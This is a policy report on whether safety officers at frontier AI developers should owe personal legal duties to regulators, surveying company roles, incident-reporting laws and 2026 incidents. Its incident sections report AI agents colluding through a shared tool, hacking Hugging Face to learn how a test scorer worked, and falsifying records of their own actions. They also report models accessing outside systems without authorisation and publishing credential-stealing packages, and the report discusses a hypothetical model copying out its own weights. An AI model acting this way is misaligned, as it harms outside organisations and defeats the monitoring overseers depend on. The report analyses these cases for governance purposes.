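# Should AI safety officers owe legal duties directly to regulators?

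## What is an AI safety officer, and what could a duty to a regulator mean?

An AI safety officer is the senior employee at a frontier developer who is responsible for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Laws usually define these companies by the computing power they use in training and by their revenue or spending. The severe risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and models that their developers can no longer control. Job titles vary, and at some companies several people share the work.

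An AI safety officer works for the company and answers to its executives. Frontier AI laws so far place reporting duties on the company, even where they mention responsible personnel. A law could also make the officer personally answerable to a government regulator. The size of this change would depend on what the officer can already do inside the company and on which of several quite different legal obligations the law imposed.

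### The role in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most clearly defined post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. It has committed to appointing one since the first version of its safety policy in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks whose current version took effect on 8 July, sets out the officer's role. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, oversees the policy's implementation and funding, decides how to interpret it, and receives reports from staff who suspect a breach.

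Every three to six months the company also publishes a Risk Report on its models. Staff experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment plans. They must report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must also approve the Risk Report if the argument for going ahead rests largely on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

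On a plain reading, the officer can stop a release by withholding approval. But in the parts of the policy on procedure and governance, Anthropic does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. It also does not specify who appoints the officer, who the officer reports to, or who can remove them, which matters because the veto would be much weaker if the chief executive could replace the officer.

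It also matters who holds the role. AI Productivity, a trade site, reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, had taken it on, apparently around the policy's October 2024 revision. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure in which a company whose initial members are the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, while the trust elects a majority of the directors. If Kaplan still holds the role, he would be hard to remove, but he would also be judging the products of a company he helps to control. A salaried successor would not have that conflict of interest, but would be easier to remove.

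Anthropic's most visible recent pause came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

OpenAI divides the role among an internal committee, its leadership and its board. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board oversees the result. A head of safety can therefore argue for a halt but cannot impose one. This arrangement may change. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety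 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that the company was revising the framework after its AI agents had broken into a platform for sharing models.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in a reorganisation in July 2026, and Saachi Jain became interim head, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to a newsletter article, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Chen defended the merger, saying it would give safety staff an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and launches, while the article describes it as a loss of independence. Both may be right, since an officer inside the research organisation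 probably learns of problems sooner but also has a manager with more reason to want the model finished.

It is also unclear which of these people a law about "the AI safety officer" would cover. In August OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had broken up its preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risks. A spokesperson said its research leads all report to Jain, "our head of safety" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). But the company also has a head of preparedness. The December 2025 advertisement for that job listed duties that included setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed further safeguards or limits on deployment (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Jain, Glaese and the head of preparedness each fit part of the definition.

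In September 2026, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is good evidence that safety findings can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that a safety officer can stop one against the leadership's wishes, because here the leadership agreed.

The safety frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 included no single post like Anthropic's. Google DeepMind assigned internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, to review its plans for handling dangerous capabilities. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model for release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. xAI planned to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for reducing one kind of danger. At all three companies, management fills these roles through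 ordinary decisions, and the people in them report only within the company. If a regulator wanted one accountable person at any of the three, the company would first have to choose one.

### Company duties and direct duties

A company duty rests on the developer as a legal entity. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, names one OpenAI company as responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law and OpenAI's Irish company as responsible for the European Union's code of practice. It mentions the heads of safety systems and of preparedness only among the people who may propose changes to the framework. If OpenAI fails to report an incident on time, the company has broken the rule, whichever employee missed the deadline.

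An officer with a direct duty owes it personally to the regulator, as well as, or instead of, the employer. If that duty is to report something, the officer breaks the law by staying silent, even on the chief executive's orders. The developer and the officer can both have duties covering the same event. For example, a law might require the developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and require the officer to report it if the developer does not.

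"Owing a duty to a regulator" can mean that the regulator can punish the officer, that the officer must give the regulator information, or that the officer acts on the regulator's behalf. People often conflate these meanings, but a law could adopt any of them without the others.

A duty to a regulator could mean only that the regulator can punish an officer who breaks a rule. For example, a statute could forbid officers from recklessly approving the release of a model that has failed a required test, and let the regulator fine or ban those who do. Such a statute would not require officers to write to the regulator or meet its staff. Most law that applies to executives works this way. The state can punish a finance director for fraud, but the director does not work for the state or have to report regularly to prosecutors.

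A statute can also give the regulator regular information from the officer without giving it any power over the officer. For example, it might require the officer's own risk assessment to reach the regulator every quarter, unedited by management, and fine only the company if the assessment doesn't arrive.

An officer who acts on the regulator's behalf exercises some government authority. For instance, the regulator might authorise a developer's employee to check safety tests against an official standard and issue an approval in the regulator's name. If the employee did this work poorly, the regulator's natural sanction would be to withdraw the authorisation. The regulator might also receive fairly little information, because it delegates the checks to avoid reading every file itself.

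The objections depend on the kind of duty. The fear that personal liability will make officers timid is an objection to punishment, but not in itself to quarterly reports. The fear that trade secrets will leak is an objection to sharing information. Concern about divided loyalty is strongest when the officer holds the regulator's own powers while drawing a salary from the company.

### Five obligations, from weakest to strongest

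The strength of the obligation is a separate question. One hypothetical case illustrates all five. During testing before release, a model copies part of its own weights to a server outside the company, and the safety officer finds out.

With permission to report, the officer may tell the regulator about the copying and the law forbids the company to retaliate, but an officer who keeps quiet faces no penalty. California's frontier AI law combines this kind of protection with a company duty. In its statement supporting the bill, SB 53, Anthropic listed whistleblower protections for staff and the developer's obligation to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law's term "critical safety incident" covers events such as stolen weights or loss of control of a model.

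A duty to answer questions truthfully begins when the regulator asks. If an inspector asks whether any model has copied its weights out of the test environment this year, the officer must answer truthfully. US federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency about a material fact, so the change would be that the officer could no longer refuse to answer. The duty's weakness is that an inspector who has never heard of the copying may not think to ask about it.

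A duty to report removes that dependence, because the officer must tell the regulator about the copying without being asked, perhaps within a few days. Such a duty needs a trigger, which is the fact or state of mind that starts the reporting period. If the trigger is certain knowledge, an officer can avoid the duty by not looking too closely. If it is mere suspicion, officers may report every odd test result to protect themselves, which is known as defensive reporting. Lawmakers often choose a trigger between the two, such as a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

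Certification requires the officer to sign a personal statement to the regulator that something is true, with liability if it is false. Before a release, for example, the officer might have to certify that no model in the test programme had copied its weights outside the company. This is more demanding than a duty to report, which covers only what the officer happens to learn, because a careful officer will check before signing.

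Much depends on the wording of the statement. A court can examine the claim "We ran these tests and obtained these results", whereas "This model is safe" is partly a forecast. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. An officer could one day have to sign such a document. OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigour of those industries would be hard, which would concern anyone who had to sign.

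The strongest duty is to refuse or stop work. The officer must block the release, or halt further training, until the company understands how the copying happened, even if the chief executive objects. The regulator relies on the officer's actions as well as their knowledge, so the officer needs the power to act. Anthropic's officer at least shares in the decision, while OpenAI's head of safety, under the 2025 framework, only makes a recommendation. A law that punished that person for failing to stop a release would punish them for someone else's decision, unless it also gave them a veto.

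The order is only approximate. An officer could have a duty to halt dangerous training but no duty to tell anyone outside the company about it. Penalties also matter, because a duty to report backed by a prison sentence may weigh more heavily on an officer than a duty to stop work backed by a reprimand.

### What the officer already owes the company

Any duty to a regulator would add to the obligations a safety officer already has. Directors, officers and agents hold power over someone else's affairs, so they owe a fiduciary duty to act in the interest of the person or company they serve, with proper care and without putting their own interests first. Someone with "officer" in their job title is not always an officer in company law, so a safety officer's exact duties depend partly on the authority the company has given them. The company's legal form can also matter. Anthropic, for example,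 is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

At-will employment is the default rule in almost every American state, including California. An employer can dismiss an employee at any time, for any reason or none, and the employee can leave just as freely. The law prohibits some reasons for dismissal, such as discrimination or retaliation against a protected whistleblower, and a contract can promise more security. A new duty to report would not by itself change the default rule. Unless the statute also restricted dismissal, an officer could be legally required to tell the regulator about the copied weights while their job depended on executives who did not want them to.

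## What do AI laws and bills now require of safety officers?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the European Union's AI Act, require the developer, not its safety officer, to report to regulators, and they fine the developer for a breach. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would do the same, but would also allow prison sentences for people who wilfully break an emergency order.

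These laws still affect the officer's job. Their deadlines begin when the company learns of an incident, and the officer may well be the first there to learn of it. Illinois law also requires outside auditors to examine how much power the company has given its senior safety staff, as the federal bill would.

| Law or bill | Status | Who receives the developer's incident report | Usual deadline | Maximum fine for the developer |
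|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
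| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable from August 2026 | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Department of Commerce | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order |

### California

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority,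 such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

The legal meaning of "critical safety incident" is narrower than the phrase suggests. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

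Deception by a model is the only type of incident that a developer must report even if there is no victim. The duty applies when a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke deception.

In the earlier example, a model copies part of its own weights to an outside server during testing. If nobody is injured, the company has to report the copying only if it involved deception of this kind. The safety officer, or a team that answers to the officer, is probably best placed to judge whether the model hid the copying from its monitors, whether the test was designed to provoke that behaviour, and whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. If the officer concludes that the copying was a harmless fault in the test software, the company has nothing to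 report. California's law therefore relies heavily on the officer's judgement without making the officer answerable for it.

The statute also leaves open whose knowledge counts as the company's. Under ordinary agency law, courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their duties, so the 15 days would probably begin when the officer discovers the incident. The company breaks the law if the officer tells the chief executive, who then does nothing, and probably also if the officer tells nobody. SB 53 does not fine the officer in either case.

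The fines for companies are modest too. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, quotes the penalty clause, under which a large developer pays up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. The clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report incidents.

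An officer may also report to the state directly but is not required to. The Office of Emergency Services must accept incident reports from members of the public as well as from developers, but it has to review only the developers' reports. Employees who manage these risks can instead take serious concerns to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation if they do.

### New York

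Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer it.

The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The period starts when they determine that one has occurred or learn facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. This trigger is stricter than California's "discovering", because a company cannot delay the deadline by keeping its internal investigation open. But New York defines an incident as California does, so the copied weights would still go unreported unless someone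 was injured or the model had deceived its developer. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

An earlier New York State Senate draft came somewhat closer to creating a named safety post. It required each large developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The final act requires developers only to describe how they institute "internal governance practices", which is California's wording. Legislators probably dropped the designation when they brought the two laws into line. The earlier clause would not have made anyone report to the state, but it would have given the regulator a known person to question after an incident and made it harder for a company to spread responsibility so widely that nobody held it.

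Under the final act, large developers must instead give the state the names of three contacts when they register. The main contact is "responsible for receiving inquiries" from the office and other government bodies. A company could give this job to a lawyer or a public policy manager who knows little about model testing. The act does not make the contact personally liable for a late or misleading answer.

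The new office could partly change this, because it can make rules to implement the act and can consider further reporting requirements, including on what happened after an incident. Its parent department's cybersecurity rules normally require a financial company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer to sign an annual statement about compliance. The office might similarly require a developer to submit a risk summary signed by its safety officer. Fining the officer over the contents would be much harder, since the act's main penalties apply only to large developers. A direct duty on the officer would probably need a new statute.

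### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require an annual independent audit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

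The reporting rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follow New York's. A developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a reportable incident has occurred. The maximum fines are the same as New York's, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

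The Illinois act also defines a "covered employee", in terms that fit safety officers well, as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents". But the act uses this definition only to determine whom its whistleblower section protects. Developers must notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities" under that section, but the section does not oblige employees to disclose anything. Legislators could reuse the definition if they later wanted to impose a duty to report, but it is too broad for a personal duty on one senior officer because it could include a junior engineer who runs tests.

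A more important difference is that, from 2028, a large developer must pay an outside auditor each year to check whether it complies with the act's safety framework and transparency rules. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. In its report, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for putting the rules into practice.

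To assess empowerment properly, an auditor would have to find out whether the safety officer can see all the test results, whether they can delay a release, and what happens when executives disagree with them. Anthropic's officer, whose approval the company's policy requires before relevant deployments, should do better in such an audit than an officer who can only make recommendations. However, the act sets no minimum for the officer's power, so a company that complied with its own framework and the rest of the act would not break the law by giving its safety officer very little. The auditor could recommend improvements, and public embarrassment might partly substitute for a legal standard.

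The state may not see the auditor's full report. The developer receives it and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and details that would compromise cybersecurity or public safety. The act requires only the lead auditor to sign the report, certifying the results. The safety officer does not have to sign anything, despite probably knowing more about the models than an outside auditor.

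### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of its safety and security chapter. Meta has declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the act.

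The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure to the AI Office, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach includes a model's weights leaving the company's control, whether or not anyone is injured. A developer would therefore probably have to report the copied weights within five days, even if it owed California no report. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

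The code also goes further than the American laws by telling companies how to divide responsibility for risk. Signatories must define who oversees the management of severe risks, who owns and manages those risks, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance that it is effective, and then allocate these tasks among the board, executives, operational teams and internal or external reviewers. A safety officer might manage the risks directly or monitor the executives who do. Under any future direct duty to regulators, an officer who manages a risk would be reporting partly on their own decisions, while one who monitors would be reporting on someone else's.

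Signatories allocate these responsibilities within the company. They also agree to give risk staff enough resources, keep them independent, and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. These commitments should help a safety officer who faces pressure to approve a model. But if a company ignores them, the European Commission's dispute is with the company. Its fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €300 million for a developer with turnover of €10 billion. That gives the board a much stronger reason to listen to its safety officer than a $1 million fine does. The officer still owes no legal duty directly to the AI Office.

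### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill was referred on 23 July to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee. In early September the bill was still awaiting committee action.

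The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of regulation. Every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers, which over three years have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organisation, an outside body licensed by the government to assess safety measures.

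Incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of the developer learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The bill would also close the gap in the state definitions by counting unauthorised access to a model's weights, their removal, or loss of control of a model as incidents even if nobody was injured. Copying weights to an outside server would therefore almost certainly be reportable, and the safety officer would have far less room to decide otherwise. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, so a report ten days late could cost about $10 million.

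For its annual audit, the bill repeats the Illinois wording on the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" and applies it to the people who implement the company's safety framework. As in Illinois, the auditor would describe the officer's power without measuring it against a legal minimum. The bill also copies New York's system of three registered contacts, the first of whom receives the government's inquiries. Members of the public could use the bill's confidential channel for reporting incidents. But the bill has no whistleblower section, so it would not itself protect an officer who went to the Under Secretary on their own initiative.

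The rules for independent verification organisations may be the most useful model for supporters of a direct duty, because these organisations would owe the government much of what supporters might want from safety officers. At least once every six months, each organisation would submit an assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Company executives would not see it first, so they could not soften it or hold it back. The assessment would identify any weakness in the developer's control of catastrophic risk and recommend corrections. The organisation's lead partner would have to certify that the assessment was accurate and omitted nothing material, that the organisation was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations.

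The developer would then have 14 days to tell the organisation how it planned to respond. The lead partner would have another seven days to sign an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original assessment, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary that opinion and a summary of the findings. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the organisation would have seven days to send a further report to the government and the developer.

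If the organisation determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must also refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. It "may refer" ordinary violations to prosecutors but does not have to. The drafters reserved compulsory referral for the rare case in which delay could be disastrous. This would limit defensive reporting, because the organisation would not break the law by failing to refer a minor breach.

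The organisation would have strong reasons to report weaknesses it found. If a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, the organisation would lose its licence unless it had identified the problem, had recommended an adequate correction, and could show that the safeguards failed because the developer did not make that correction. In return, it would be broadly immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only if the organisation's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A safety officer would not have this pressure to report or this protection.

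However, the organisation would depend on the company for much of its information. Very large developers would have to give it timely access to unredacted records, systems and personnel, including the safety officer, and would face fines if they refused. But verifiers who visit periodically may not think to ask about an odd result from a recent training run, and the bill does not require the officer to volunteer it. The developer would have to report the result if it amounted to a critical safety incident. For less serious warning signs, the government would rely on the verifiers asking the right questions or on employees choosing to speak.

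### Emergency orders and personal punishment

Individuals would face punishment only under the bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on new findings.

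An order would bind the developer and anyone who knew of the order and acted with the developer in the restricted work. Anyone bound could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A person who wilfully broke an order, or wilfully directed, induced or procured a breach, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

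Suppose the Secretary ordered a company to stop using a model internally, the chief executive decided to continue, and the safety officer knowingly signed the approval. Both the officer and the chief executive could be at serious risk of prosecution. An officer who knew about the breach but kept quiet would not normally commit the offence, which covers breaking an order or causing others to break it. The provision also does not apply until an order exists, although the officer's knowledge would be most useful to the government before then.

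This creates personal liability but no duty to report. It would still give a safety officer more leverage once the government had intervened, because an officer who refused to approve further use could point to the prison sentence that everyone involved might face.

### What would happen to the state laws

California, New York and Illinois have procedures for letting developers meet state incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, states could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether this covers existing laws, but the ban on enforcement suggests that the drafters meant to displace much of what the three states have enacted.

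It is less clear whether a state could put a duty on the officer personally. The bill bars obligations on AI developers, and it defines a developer as an "entity" that builds, trains or owns a model. A state could argue that a duty on a named employee is not an obligation on the entity. Developers would reply that a report from their safety officer about their own models is effectively a report from them, and that Congress wanted one national system. The developers' argument seems stronger where the officer reports as part of their job and uses company records. Congress could settle the question by stating whether the ban covers duties on individuals.

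### Proposals for a named officer

California came closer to requiring a personal certification with SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance and to make an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Earlier drafts put that certification under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that provision in August 2024 after the industry objected.

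SB 1047 would have required a top executive, not necessarily the safety officer, to sign the statement. There is a good argument for that choice, since a chief technology officer usually has more power to correct a problem than a head of safety does. But the signatory would have depended on safety staff for the facts. If the safety officer had disagreed with the statement, the bill would not have required the officer to tell the state.

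Anthropic's 2025 transparency framework, a proposal for legislation, called for a corporate officer responsible for carrying out their company's safety framework. This resembles the clause that New York dropped. It would make clear who holds the job, a real change at companies that divide the work among committees, but the officer would still answer to the company.

In Britain, Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a private member's bill on AI regulation in the House of Lords in 2023 and again in March 2025. The bill would make ministers issue regulations requiring any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to designate an "AI responsible officer". The officer would have to ensure that the business used AI safely, ethically and without discrimination and, as far as reasonably practicable, that the data it used was unbiased. Quoted companies, broadly those listed on a major stock exchange,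 would name the officer in their annual strategic reports.

Lord Holmes's bill assigns duties to the officer's post, so it comes closer to a direct duty than the American laws do. But it does not require the officer to report incidents to a regulator. It also covers so many businesses, including a shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers, that the officer would often be a manager who has little in common with the person who decides whether a frontier model is safe to train. None of these proposals would let a regulator approve the officer's appointment or ban them from the job, as British financial regulators can with senior managers at banks.

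## Why might company duties, whistleblower rights and outside auditors not be enough?

The case for a direct duty on AI safety officers rests on four premises:

1. Regulators depend on facts that only people inside the developer know.
2. The developer decides which of those facts the law requires it to report.
3. The developer often gains from silence.
4. A named person with a duty of their own would decide differently.

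If all four premises are true, company duties will miss incidents that a direct duty would catch. The AI incidents of 2026 support some of the premises better than others. Developers had a lot of discretion over what they reported. But officials said the best-known incident did not meet the definition in California's law, so the law did not require a report. An officer with a personal duty under the same definition would not have had to report it either.

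### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its AI agents could exploit software vulnerabilities. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. The fullest outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

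Some of the agents had tasks that the benchmark's developers had unintentionally made impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found traces of other agents' activity in a shared tool for installing software packages, and they began leaving messages for each other there. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

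OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and notified the European authorities. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, so deception by a model was the only reporting category that could plausibly have applied.

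It arguably did apply, because ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, and agents had falsified records that OpenAI could have used to monitor them. But the law also requires the deception to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal think tank, calls this "a judgment a developer cannot make with confidence" in its recommendations for California. METR published its findings about the falsified records sixteen days after the hearing, so officials may have ruled the incident out without knowing how much deception it involved.

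### Who knows what happened

Outsiders relied on OpenAI for much of what they learned about the breach. The company limited METR's investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded its own response and plans to fix the problem. Yet Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, called it "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". A senior safety officer could probably answer that question for a regulator that could not answer it itself.

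Other incidents had outside witnesses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute published its own report in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists AI developers, independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that agents had breached among those who revealed recent incidents.

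Attacks on other organisations have victims who can complain, so regulators depend on insiders more for events that leave no trace outside the company, such as copied weights, a model that evades its monitors, or an alarming result in a training run. Government testers can find some of these problems, but only if they have access. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release.

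Sometimes insiders don't know about an incident either. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

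An officer who had to report whatever they knew would have had nothing to report about the January incident for about seven months. A duty to look for incidents might have helped. LawAI recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and an officer who had to certify that none had occurred would have a personal reason to want them. But no person can read 481 million transcripts. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had selected, and METR relied heavily on what it called "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts. An officer's certificate would depend largely on this kind of AI review.

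### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic give a better idea of what outsiders can learn when a developer cooperates. In October, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

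The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, examples that the company had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who read only the public version would have formed too favourable an impression. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

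METR had much more access for its next project, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a reasonable concern, but the redactions meant that METR couldn't publish evidence it had seen. A confidential report to a regulator, from either METR or the safety officer, would largely avoid this problem.

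But it would not have settled METR's main disagreement with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both sides had seen the evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to judge whether such assessments are adequate, so the officer presumably shared the company's view. A duty to report a crossed threshold has no effect if the officer sincerely believes the models haven't crossed it.

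### Who decides what is reportable

The RubyGems incident is better evidence for a direct duty. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of software packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI apparently did not report this to the European AI Office. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

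OpenAI may have had a defensible legal reason. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", but it defines the term for AI systems, meaning products built on models. The definition covers roughly the same harms as the Code of Practice, including serious harm to property, but leaves out cybersecurity breaches. "Property" here seems to mean physical objects, in which case most cyberattacks are not serious incidents.

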